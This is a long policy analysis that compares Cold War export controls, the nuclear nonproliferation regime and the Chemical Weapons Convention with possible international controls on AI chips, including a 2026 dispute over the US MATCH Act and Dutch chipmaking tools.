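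Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said after the meeting that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He offered closer coordination as equals but said that Europe's existing controls had no leaks. That claim is hard to reconcile with the servicing work the Dutch government still allows, unless he meant only that companies obey the current rules.

France's trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, went further, saying the EU would "have a response" if the law affected European companies, according to The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*. The Dutch wanted the EU to quickly examine what legal protection it could offer. One possibility is the Blocking Statute, which applies only to laws on an official list, so the EU would first have to add the MATCH Act. ASML could then face penalties in Europe for complying with the American law.

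Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, left room for a compromise. He welcomed US officials' willingness to keep talking and said the administration could choose not to implement the law. The Dutch therefore seem to be preparing for Congress to pass it.

Japan faces many of the same demands. The Senate bill would cover Nikon's immersion machines as well as ASML's, and Tokyo Electron depends even more on Chinese sales than ASML does. Both versions of the bill would also put the Japanese government's licensing decisions under American review.

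### Persuasion and compulsion compared

The United States asked for one cancelled sale in 2019. By 2026 it wanted allies to shut major customers out of an established business.

| | 2019 | 2022 to 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American request | Stop the first EUV sale | License top-end tools, then older immersion machines | Deny more tools to China and restrict servicing |
| What the Americans offered | An intelligence assessment | Freedom to write and apply national rules | Relief from US controls after an ally matches them; unspecified incentives |
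| What they threatened or did | Diplomatic pressure | US licensing of some Dutch machines | US control of allied tools, parts and servicing |
| Time taken | Settled in 2019 | 9 to 11 months for the first rules; 23 for older immersion machines | No agreement eight months after the bill's introduction |
| Result | No EUV exports to China | Partial alignment | European opposition |

The United States used pressure in all three episodes, so comparing them is not enough to show that persuasion works and compulsion fails. The 2026 request would also cost the allies far more than the earlier ones, so they might have refused it even if the Americans had asked politely. In 2024 the Dutch took over the licensing of machines that the Americans had already begun to control, which suggests the Dutch may prefer a strict rule of their own to an American one.

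The MATCH Act could produce the same outcome on a larger scale. If the Dutch believed the controls were coming anyway, they could recover authority over ASML's exports by writing equivalent rules themselves. But a club also needs its members to share intelligence and check end users, and a government that joined under protest might do as little of this as it could.

The bill is much more specific about threats than about rewards. The Senate version calls an agreement with "positive incentives" the best and most sustainable route, and it requires officials to describe possible incentives to Congress within 90 days. It does not promise or fund any. The Dutch can therefore work out the consequences of refusing, but they cannot tell what they would gain by agreeing beyond relief from US controls.

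Amuse on X describes a hypothetical bargain that the MATCH Act might prevent. Jetten would stop servicing the best Dutch machines at several advanced Chinese factories immediately, share intelligence on buyers and let the United States check compliance. In return, he would want case-by-case licensing for a defined set of older factories. A US president might prefer this to a broader ban that took months to have an effect, but the Act would let the president accept it only if it had the same practical effect as the American controls.

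Jetten planned to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Congress could strengthen Trump's position by keeping the deadline but letting him accept a narrower agreement for a fixed period. The sponsors have reason not to trust him with that much discretion, since he has already relaxed the chip controls in exchange for a share of the proceeds.

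## What CoCom and its successors achieved

From 1950 to 1994, the United States led its allies in using the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc and China. CoCom survived long after the United States had lost most of its power to make allies take part, which is encouraging for a similar group of chip suppliers. But CoCom's members broadly agreed that the Soviet Union was a military threat, and they still struggled to police their own companies.

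### Lists, exceptions and vetoes

CoCom had no treaty and no power to punish a member. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, concluded that the founders had probably made only a gentlemen's agreement to follow rules they all accepted. Mid-level diplomats and technical specialists ran it from Paris. Members kept the committee's work largely secret because publicity might have exposed governments to criticism at home, according to Casey's *Export Controls—International Coordination* (2023), which draws on Michael Mastanduno's history *Economic Containment*. West German officials told OTA that CoCom would probably collapse if parliaments had to ratify it.

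The members kept three lists, covering munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. They argued mostly about the industrial list, because it included civilian products with military uses, such as computers and jet engines. Members agreed not to sell the most sensitive of these goods to communist countries. They could sell a second group in limited quantities, and a third in any quantity if they monitored the buyer and reported the sale. By one estimate, the embargo list grew from 86 items in 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, then shrank to 118 by July 1958.

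A company that wanted to sell an embargoed computer to Moscow had to persuade its own government to ask CoCom for an exception, which any other member could veto. Members rarely used this veto. They refused 12 of 1,380 requests in 1974 and 31 of 1,087 in 1977, and the United States objected in 30 of those 31 cases. These figures probably understate how much CoCom restricted trade, since companies had little reason to pursue hopeless requests. By 1977 American firms were making almost half the requests, probably because they led the world in computers.

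A government could also override a refusal by claiming a national interest, but a US official told OTA that this had happened only about 12 times in 30 years. It was easier to export without asking. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel 1989) describes a case from 1976, when an American firm, Cyril Bath, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government first refused, then relented because similar presses were available from French companies, which had already exported theirs without consulting CoCom. The French never admitted this, so CoCom rejected the American firm's application.

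### Why governments stayed

At first, aid gave the United States great leverage over Western Europe. In 1949 it gave the region $6.3 billion, more than three times the value of the region's trade with Eastern Europe. Under the Battle Act of 1951, the United States threatened to end aid to any country that exported restricted goods to communist states. Presidents never carried out the threat, and sometimes used CoCom exceptions to justify continuing the aid. By 1955 Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth more than the aid.

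The members stayed in CoCom anyway. Nobody OTA interviewed in the West German or French government questioned the need to keep weapons from communist countries. Japan depended on American military protection, and the list gave it a convenient reason to refuse Soviet or Chinese requests for sensitive machinery. Some German officials also valued CoCom because they thought it made Japan more careful. Each government therefore benefited from membership even without American aid. A chip club could similarly let the Dutch tell China that a refusal was a joint decision.

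The United States strained this arrangement by controlling more exports than the other members did. In 1978 President Carter refused to let Sperry-Univac sell a computer to Tass, the Soviet news agency. A French company eventually won the contract, and Carter reversed the policy the following year. German officials told OTA that they found such changes bewildering.

### Effects on Soviet technology and on members

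CoCom became stricter after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. Members agreed to allow no exceptions for sales of embargoed goods to the Soviet Union, held their first ministerial meeting in 25 years, and added items such as robotics and chipmaking equipment to the embargo list. In 1987 the National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* judged CoCom "reasonably effective, albeit imperfect". The panel based this on the improved list and most members' commitment to it, not on a measurement of how far the controls had set back Soviet industry.

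The state of Soviet computing is consistent with a successful embargo. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston 1998) reports that a 1991 joint study by the American and Russian academies found that Russian manufacturers could not yet match Intel's 386 processor, which was by then ordinary in American desktop computers. But central planning could also explain much of the gap. Wrubel cites one analyst who thought the Soviet Union made poor use even of the Western technology it managed to import.

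Soviet agents also got around the controls on a large scale. Wrubel cites an estimate that they had illicitly obtained 30,000 pieces of equipment and 40,000 technical documents since the late 1970s. The thefts also suggest that the controls restricted supply, since the Soviet Union would have had less reason to steal technology it could buy openly. CoCom probably delayed Soviet technology, but this evidence doesn't show by how much.

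CoCom's controls burdened its members unevenly. Trade with the East made up 1.7 percent of American exports, but between 2 and 6 percent of the total trade of the larger European countries. American companies, however, faced more rules. The United States required licences for 625 categories of goods, 70 percent of which were not on the CoCom list. Getting CoCom's approval added an average of 40 days to most American export cases. Allies suspected that the United States delayed their requests for commercial gain, but the National Academies panel found no evidence that it used the exceptions process that way.

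The panel thought controls were weakest on sales to non-member countries, because few members checked what happened to goods there. It also thought the list was too long to enforce. Removing an item required unanimity, so one government could keep a control that the others no longer believed in and might stop enforcing. The panel wanted to end that requirement. The Los Angeles Times' *Allies to Tighten Export Controls* reported that the members agreed in January 1988 to tighten enforcement and shorten the list. A chip club could likewise ask toolmaking countries to control fewer machines but enforce those controls more strictly.

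### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

By 1980 the Soviet Union had learned from an American spy ring that the US Navy could track Soviet submarines by the noise of their propellers. A Soviet trade organization looked for machines that could cut quieter propellers. It found Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba, through a small Japanese trading firm.

In 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to sell the Soviet Union four propeller-milling machines for $17.4 million. Each could move its cutting tools along nine axes at once, and CoCom barred sales of machines with three or more axes. Toshiba Machine therefore told the Japanese trade ministry that it was exporting a two-axis model for a civilian plant. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company that supplied the computers to guide the machines, misled Norwegian officials in a similar way. The machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad,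 and four five-axis machines worth $10.7 million followed, disguised as drilling equipment, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014).

Japan's licensing system was easy to evade. It relied largely on companies to describe their exports truthfully, according to a later account by the National Academies. No Japanese official noticed that the machines shipped did not match the licence. Engineers from Japan and Norway travelled to the Soviet Union six times to install them, and Western intelligence agencies apparently noticed nothing until 1985.

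Wrubel gives two accounts of the discovery. Japanese officials said the trading firm's Moscow manager demanded money to keep quiet, didn't get it, and wrote to CoCom in December 1985. Pentagon officials said they had inferred the sale from a series of clues. The public learned of the sale only in April 1987, from a Detroit newspaper.

The penalties were mixed:

- A Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine $15,000 and gave two executives suspended sentences, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba*.
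- The Japanese government barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million.
- Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, although the parent company denied knowing about the sales.
- Norway closed Kongsberg's trading arm and charged its manager.
- Congressional negotiators agreed to ban imports from Toshiba Machine for three years, and government purchases from its parent for the same period.

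The fine was trivial compared with sales of $28 million, but the export ban was not. If a firm compared only those sales with the $100 million, breaking the rules would be unprofitable if the chance of detection exceeded about 28 percent. A company that expected nobody to check its licence would probably have estimated a lower chance.

Japan and Norway then tightened their export controls. Japan raised the maximum prison term from three years to five and planned to increase its inspectors from 34 to 80. Norway had only six officials overseeing export licences, compared with 488 in the US Commerce Department's licensing office. The Norwegian government planned to hire more and to extend the time limit for prosecutions from two years to ten. The Reagan administration opposed mandatory sanctions on the two companies because it thought the real problem was weak national controls, according to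 a September statement from the Reagan Library (1987).

Governments cooperated less when an investigation threatened to embarrass them. A Norwegian police report named French, West German, Italian and British companies suspected of similar sales. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reported that, of the countries involved, only West Germany responded to Norway's requests for help, and that Norwegian trade officials had destroyed important papers.

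It is much less certain how much the sale helped the Soviet navy. Estimates of the damage to the United States range from $1 billion to $100 billion. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reported that American officials gave conflicting answers on whether Soviet propellers became quieter before or after the machines arrived. The case is therefore better evidence about enforcement than about the value of the embargo. Two governments accepted the rules but failed to apply them because they believed what their exporters wrote on a form.

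### Supercomputers and moving thresholds

The nearest precedent for controls on AI chips is a now-dormant US–Japanese arrangement on supercomputers. In 1984 the two countries, which led the industry, agreed to control exports to everywhere except themselves and Canada. Johnston says the system worked until the middle or late 1980s. Supercomputers were huge, manufacturers built only a few, and buyers needed the maker's help to keep them running, so it was hard to acquire and use one secretly. American firms still complained that Japan enforced the rules less strictly than the United States did. James Lewis of CSIS suggests the arrangement as a better model for a new regime than Wassenaar, which has a large membership.

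Ordinary computers then reached the speeds that the controls covered. Officials measured performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and in the early 1990s the two governments applied safeguards to exports of computers above 195 MTOPS. By 1993 workstations, the powerful desktop machines that engineers used, exceeded that limit. The Clinton administration raised its definition of a supercomputer to 2,000 MTOPS that year. By August 2000 American companies needed a licence to sell a computer to countries such as Russia and China only if it exceeded 28,000 MTOPS, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. That threshold was 14 times the 1993 definition of a supercomputer.

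Buyers could also link cheaper machines together. One industry group complained that workstations could be upgraded into supercomputers like "a Lego set" by swapping in faster processors. A Stanford study, *Building on the Basics*, argued that governments could not effectively control some computers, and put the practical limit at 7,000 MTOPS (GAO 1998). The administration relied on the study when it relaxed the rules in 1996. But GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the study lacked evidence for its conclusion and had not examined what countries of concern could do with the machines. In 1997 American-made supercomputers turned up in Russian nuclear weapons laboratories. Technology made the old limits impractical, but governments also chose how far to raise them, and computer companies lobbied hard for higher ones.

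The United States could stay ahead of Russia and China by raising the export limits, but it could not keep them below a fixed level of computing power. A chip agreement that raised its threshold as chips improved would have the same weakness, because other countries would eventually get the compute that had seemed dangerous when the agreement began.

The Biden administration rejected this moving standard in September 2022, when National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in some technologies. Wolf quotes the speech in *Plurilateral Controls and a New Export Control Regime Are Needed*. That aim makes it harder to offer allies CoCom's bargain, a shorter control list in exchange for stricter enforcement, because there is no obvious point at which an older product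 becomes safe to sell.

### Why the Wassenaar Arrangement is weaker

When the Soviet Union began to open up, CoCom's members had less reason to deny it technology. The National Academies' *Elements of a New Response* (1991) described a shift from refusing sales to approving them with conditions on how the buyer used the goods. The members dissolved CoCom in 1994, and two years later they joined other countries, including Russia, in the Wassenaar Arrangement. Lewis writes that European governments wanted to reduce controls while the United States wanted to preserve them. Western governments also used the broad membership to try to draw Russia and former Soviet allies into cooperation on security.

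Wassenaar has no named target. Its members agree on a control list by consensus, but each government decides whether to license a sale. The United States could have vetoed a proposed Dutch sale of an embargoed machine under CoCom, but under Wassenaar it can only try to persuade the Dutch government to refuse. William Reinsch writes in CSIS's *Wa, Wa, Wassenaar!* that members meet to make decisions only once a year and have no way to expel Russia. He expects that if they tried, three or four countries might leave instead of one.

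*Revising export control lists* (2018) points out that companies and regulators interpret the same list entry differently, but CoCom's members could argue about a doubtful case before the goods were shipped.

Wassenaar's members have worked around Russia's vetoes by acting in smaller groups. The Wassenaar control list is a minimum, so members may add national controls. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States and more than 30 other countries began imposing similar controls on exports to Russia. Wolf notes that most European governments had to impose theirs under sanctions law. The American, Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking tools in 2023 also bypassed Wassenaar.

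These arrangements solve the problem of adding items, but they don't restore CoCom's veto over individual sales. Lewis doubts that countries would give the United States that power again. A new club would probably have to settle for members' promises to consult one another and not to approve sales that another member has refused, which would depend more on trust than a veto does.

### Missiles and chemical weapons

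The Australia Group, founded in 1985, coordinates export controls on goods that could help make chemical or biological weapons. The Missile Technology Control Regime followed in 1987. Like the nuclear suppliers' arrangements, both target a type of weapon rather than a bloc of countries, and both leave licensing to national governments. Lewis thinks the missile regime's combination of a political agreement, shared norms and a common list still works.

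The regimes did less well against Iraq, whose secret weapons programmes, discovered after the 1991 Gulf War, showed how much a determined buyer could achieve. Johnston reports that Stephen Bryen, a critic of looser computer controls, told Congress in 1993 that governments would have taken more care over some exports if other countries had reviewed their licences. Both regimes were young when Iraq was buying, so its success is weak evidence of their value today. But it does support Bryen's point that governments can agree on what is dangerous and still approve the wrong sales. A US initiative of 1990 later became a basis for expanding the Australia Group's list.

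| Regime | Shared threat | Membership | Decision rule | Enforcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom, 1950–1994 | Soviet military power | The United States and close allies | Unanimity on the list and on each exception | National, with no penalties for governments | Probably slowed Soviet technology, by an uncertain amount |
| US–Japanese supercomputer controls, from 1984 | Use in weapons design | The two leading makers | Bilateral agreement | National licences and safeguards | Worked while the machines were rare |
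| Australia Group, from 1985 | Chemical and biological weapons | Broad | Consensus | National | A common list, later expanded; Iraq's programmes exposed early gaps |
| Missile Technology Control Regime, from 1987 | Missile proliferation | A few makers at first, more later | Consensus | National | Shared norms and a common list; effect on missile programmes uncertain |
| Wassenaar Arrangement, from 1996 | No named target | 42 countries, including Russia | Consensus on the list; each government decides on its own sales | National and voluntary | A common minimum list, with new controls blocked since 2022 |

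## What the nuclear and chemical regimes achieved

CoCom and its successors mostly restricted exports. The nuclear and chemical regimes also gave countries benefits in return for restraint and sent inspectors to check that they kept their promises. During the Cold War, the superpowers raced to build nuclear weapons but worked together to slow their spread, especially to their own allies. These cooperative controls were weaker than some people wanted, but *Strategic Trade Controls and Emerging Tech* (2023) judges them more stable and successful than attempts to deny conventional military technology to communist countries. Several AI proposals copy the nuclear and chemical regimes' combination of benefits and inspections.

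### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 the US government asked a board of consultants how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency, led the board, and J. Robert Oppenheimer was its main physicist. The introduction to the State Department's *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) also lists a Monsanto executive as a member. The board proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium mines, oversee dangerous plants and license peaceful uses. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) explains that uranium then seemed rare enough for one organization to control.

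Bernard Baruch, President Truman's negotiator, added penalties. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* says he wanted "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no member of the UN Security Council could veto. Five days after he presented the plan in June 1946, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with countries banning nuclear weapons first and discussing enforcement later. At the end of the year, ten of the twelve members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, so it went no further.

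The order of the steps was a serious problem. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that Baruch's first step was a survey of Soviet resources, with no equivalent step by the United States. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, said the Soviet Union had only two cards to play: the Americans did not know how far its research had got or how much uranium it had. The United States could have learned both and then abandoned the plan, keeping its bombs. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to disarm without any way to tell whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb.

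Inspections created another conflict, because any thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet military secrets. The argument over the veto mattered less than it seemed because, as Wallace noted, if a country broke the treaty, the others could act against it whatever the Security Council decided.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb and expected their monopoly to last for years. Stalin started a crash programme to build his own in August 1945. In November 1946 he approved a Soviet proposal for permanent international control with inspection bodies, but the Wilson Center cautions that this doesn't mean he wanted an agreement. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his bomb.

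A treaty limiting AI training would face the same problem of which step comes first. If China had to reveal its data centres before the United States accepted any limit, China would give up its secrets in return for a promise. Small reciprocal steps would be safer for both sides, though the country ahead in AI would still have more to lose by stopping.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

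The next American proposal was much less ambitious. In 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share peaceful nuclear technology with countries that promised not to use it for weapons. This led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957, which inspects nuclear facilities but does not own them. By then, prospectors had found too much uranium for anyone to control all the mines.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which countries began signing in 1968, turned this offer into a general bargain. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which had already tested nuclear weapons, could keep them for the time being. All other members promised never to acquire any and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Almost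 every country has joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did.

IAEA inspectors rely on accounting. A plant's operator records every movement of uranium and plutonium, and inspectors compare the records with what they count and measure. For each period they calculate the "material unaccounted for":

MUF = (B + R − S) − E

B is the stock at the beginning, R is what the plant received, S is what it shipped, and E is the stock that inspectors find at the end. If a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg, it should have 600 kg left. If inspectors find only 590 kg, 10 kg is missing, which is more than the 8 kg that the IAEA assumes is enough for a bomb.

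But the missing 10 kg might be a measurement error. A standard error of 1 percent of the plutonium the plant receives would be 80 kg. To limit false alarms to 5 percent, inspectors would have to ignore any shortfall below about 130 kg. They would have a 95 percent chance of noticing a theft only if it reached about 264 kg, enough for 33 bombs. The IAEA therefore adds cameras, seals and more frequent checks at plants that process loose material. At an ordinary power station, inspectors can count the fuel assemblies.

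AI chips are more like fuel assemblies, since inspectors can count them exactly. However, a count does not show what the chips are computing.

### How failures changed the rules

India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which agreed on common conditions for nuclear sales. At first, a buyer had to accept inspections only of what it imported, so it could still run other plants without inspection. Nicholas Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, notes that in 1978 the United States began to require inspections of all a buyer's nuclear facilities. The NSG adopted the same rule only in 1992, so American exporters faced stricter terms than some of their competitors for 14 years.

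Iraq exposed a gap in the inspections themselves. It belonged to the NPT and let the IAEA visit its declared sites while it built a weapons programme elsewhere. The US Central Intelligence Agency reported in 1983 that it had found no identifiable weapons programme, because it expected the Iraqis to use a large foreign reactor, but they secretly pursued uranium enrichment instead. According to Miller, Iraq was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War ended the programme.

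The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it must report much more, including uranium mining, related research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit undeclared places at short notice and take dust and soil samples. Traces of enriched uranium can reveal a plant's past activity long after the uranium has been removed. But the Protocol is voluntary, so the countries that most need watching can refuse it.

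Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leader of Pakistan's enrichment programme, evaded supplier countries' controls by selling centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through workshops and middlemen in several countries. In 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship taking parts from a Malaysian factory to Libya. Braun and Chyba call this kind of trade second-tier proliferation and say it strongly challenges a regime built on controlling supply. In 2004 the UN Security Council required every country to have export controls and to outlaw private trade in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Many countries still lacked the staff to enforce those laws.

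North Korea showed that a country could use the NPT for years and then leave. In 1992 IAEA analysis suggested that the country had probably already made enough plutonium for one or two bombs. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production from 1994 but collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty still allows members to leave on three months' notice. In 2009 the Security Council encouraged exporters to reserve the right to demand their equipment back from a country that withdraws. Suppliers could put the same term in contracts for AI chips, but recovering the chips would be harder.

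In 2008, under American pressure, the NSG weakened its rule by letting members sell nuclear technology to India, which had nuclear weapons and had never joined the NPT. India promised to separate its civilian and military plants, open the civilian ones to inspection and continue its pause in nuclear testing. Supporters argued that the deal brought more of India's industry under inspection. Critics replied that India had received the main reward for joining the treaty without giving up its weapons.

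The exception fits a broader pattern in nuclear trade. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann found strong evidence that suppliers use civilian nuclear deals to strengthen political relationships, and very little evidence that concern about the spread of weapons explains whom they help. An agency that certified countries to receive AI chips should expect similar pressure to certify a valuable ally.

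### Did controlling supply slow weapons programmes?

The nuclear bargain might have spread weapons by spreading the skills to make them. Matthew Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, tested this with data on more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the likelihood.

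Miller found a much weaker link for nuclear power. For each country in each year from 1954 to 2000, he recorded whether it had a power reactor running or under construction and whether it began to seek nuclear weapons. Countries with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek weapons. Among countries that did seek them, those with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to get them.

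His longer record, which runs to 2009, helps to explain this. Twenty-eight countries began or inherited nuclear energy programmes and never sought a bomb. Seventeen countries sought one after 1953:

| When the country had an energy programme | Countries |
|---|---|
| Before it sought weapons | Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran, Pakistan |
| Only after it had begun to seek weapons | France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea, Taiwan |
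| At no time while it sought weapons | Australia, China, Egypt, Iraq, Israel, Libya, Syria |

Only Argentina had a working power reactor before it began, and scholars disagree about whether it ever intended to build a bomb.

Miller argues that nuclear power might discourage weapons, even though it adds technical skill, because a power programme attracts inspectors and spies and makes sanctions more costly. Thirty-one countries had working nuclear energy programmes when he wrote, but only twelve made fuel for the most common type of reactor, and eleven of those belonged to the NSG.

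The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The agreements Fuhrmann counts include training and research reactors, which give a country useful skills without making its electricity depend on foreign fuel, while Miller counts power reactors. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a government that wants a bomb has a reason to ask for civilian help. With only 17 countries seeking weapons, a few doubtful cases could change the results.

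The most sensitive nuclear equipment is in plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium, because these plants can make the explosive material itself. Miller reports that Matthew Kroenig and other researchers have linked help with sensitive nuclear technology to the spread of weapons. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Parsing Hype* (2010), Kroenig emphasized help from other states, whose resources can undermine export controls. For AI, chipmaking tools resemble enrichment plants because they let a country supply itself. AI chips are more like reactors, except that they don't need refuelling, so a supplier has less leverage after delivery.

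Blocking such sales sometimes worked. In the 1970s the United States tried to stop exports of enrichment or plutonium technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. Miller says it wholly or partly succeeded each time, by stopping the exports or getting stricter safeguards. Pakistan still built a bomb, so hindering a weapons programme does not necessarily end it.

R. Scott Kemp thinks policymakers rely too much on supplier controls. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he rejects the belief that most countries need foreign technology to make nuclear weapons. Miller describes Kemp's evidence that countries with modest technical skills can build gas centrifuges themselves, and that most that did so avoided detection. Supplier controls cannot stop a country that can make the technology itself, and better training methods could eventually create a similar problem for AI.

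Sanctions can also work without being imposed. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller argues that a credible American threat of sanctions deters the countries that depend most on the United States from starting nuclear weapons programs. The countries that go ahead are the ones least afraid of sanctions, so the sanctions governments impose tend to fail. Counting only imposed sanctions therefore makes the policy look less effective than it is. An AI agreement could be underrated in the same way if it deterred countries from starting forbidden projects.

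Rewards seem to work better than threats at getting countries to reverse nuclear weapons programmes, though it depends on the policy. Petrovics (2021), in *The Right Tool*, finds that offers of lasting cooperation are the most likely to succeed, while some prominent forms of coercion are the most likely to backfire. Between 1968 and 2010, members of the nuclear regime were more likely to seek weapons when other countries had recently committed more violations. If an early breach of an AI agreement went unpunished, the encouragement to other countries could therefore do more damage than the forbidden training run itself.

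### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons for every member. Unlike the NPT, it makes no exception for powerful countries, so the United States and Russia had to destroy their stocks too. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

The Convention had to regulate a huge private industry without shutting it down, so it sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. The first covers nerve agents such as sarin and other chemicals with few uses except as weapons. The second covers chemicals with some commercial uses, and the third covers those that companies make in large quantities. The limits are strictest for the first list and loosest for the third. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a second-list chemical used to make ink that can also be used to make mustard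 gas. A company that uses more than a tonne of it a year must report this through its government. If the company uses more than ten tonnes, the OPCW can send inspectors to check that the reports are true and that the plant is not making anything forbidden.

A member that suspects another of cheating can also demand a challenge inspection anywhere in that country, including at undeclared sites. The country cannot refuse, though it can cover sensitive equipment. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. Under MIRI's draft AI treaty, by contrast, either the United States or China could block a short-notice inspection alone. But no government has ever requested a challenge inspection from the OPCW. A strong legal power is not much use if governments fear that using it would harm diplomatic relations, or embarrass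 them if inspectors found nothing.

Trade restrictions gave countries a reason to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, as they did under the Montreal Protocol. Since 2000, the Convention has barred members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. This rule helped win chemical companies' support. American companies had already advised negotiators and hosted trial inspections, which helped produce rules that protected trade secrets. They then lobbied the US Senate to ratify the treaty, partly because they would lose foreign customers if the United States stayed out.

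AI companies might support an agreement for the same reasons if it protected their model weights and opened more markets than it closed. However, the chemical industry gave up very little, because it did not make its money from chemical weapons. A cap on AI training would restrict the main product of the companies whose help governments need.

By 2023 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the chemical weapons stocks they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but OPCW investigators later found that its forces had used sarin and chlorine after it joined. Finding undeclared stocks is harder than destroying declared ones, and Russia protected Syria from punishment in the Security Council.

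### How well the comparison fits AI

Belfield finds these regimes useful models for AI, as do Al Ramiah and colleagues, who think the nuclear and chemical treaties, with the Wassenaar Arrangement, show that governments can control dangerous technologies by combining laws, inspections and cooperation. Zaidi and Dafoe see value in the early nuclear debates, but list several ways nuclear technology is a poor analogy for AI. The comparison works much better for chips than for finished models.

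| Question | Nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a physical signature? | Radioactive material and large reactors, but small centrifuge plants are easy to hide | Little to distinguish a weapons plant from an ordinary one | Large data centres are visible; copies of models are not |
| Who owns the technology? | Mostly states in the early decades | Mostly private companies | Mostly private companies |
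| How fast does it change? | Slowly | Slowly | The compute needed for a given ability falls at least threefold a year on most estimates |
| How valuable are civilian uses? | High for power; low for bomb-grade material | High for industry; low for nerve agents | High, often for the same models that pose the danger |
| Do governments agree on the danger? | Broadly | Broadly | Much less |

Belfield notes that each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. Export controls on AI chips would therefore have to cover fewer companies than nuclear controls did. But a thief needs only a few servers to run a stolen model, whereas a stolen bomb design is useless without plutonium or enriched uranium. Zaidi and Dafoe also think governments can monitor nuclear activity from outside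 more easily than AI development, and can control the nuclear supply chain with less disruption to industry.

Private ownership of AI makes the Chemical Weapons Convention a better guide than the NPT. The convention's inspectors routinely enter commercial plants, which suggests that governments can inspect companies without revealing all the companies' secrets. But Zaidi and Dafoe warn that private companies will probably keep advancing AI whatever governments do. The early nuclear programmes depended on government money, so governments could stop them by cutting their funding.

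**Speed of change.** The Additional Protocol came six years after the Gulf War. If the compute needed for a given AI system fell threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of 729 over the same period. An AI agreement could not rely on negotiating a remedy this slowly after each failure. RAND's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* similarly concludes that as costs fall, more people have a reason to acquire a dangerous capability, so export controls and cloud rules can delay its spread only for a limited time. Governments can extend the delay by investing in enforcement, but they may eventually be unable to sustain the burden.

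Nuclear inspectors can tell civilian reactor fuel from bomb material because power stations normally use uranium enriched to about 5 percent, while bombs typically need about 90 percent. No measure that simple separates a useful AI model from a dangerous one. AI chips are more like centrifuges, which can make either kind of uranium. Nuclear inspectors therefore have to monitor how operators use them, and AI inspectors would have to do the same with chips.

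The military value of AI may also be harder to limit than that of nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that once a country can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack, extra bombs add little. They see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful, so it would be harder to persuade a leading country that it already had enough.

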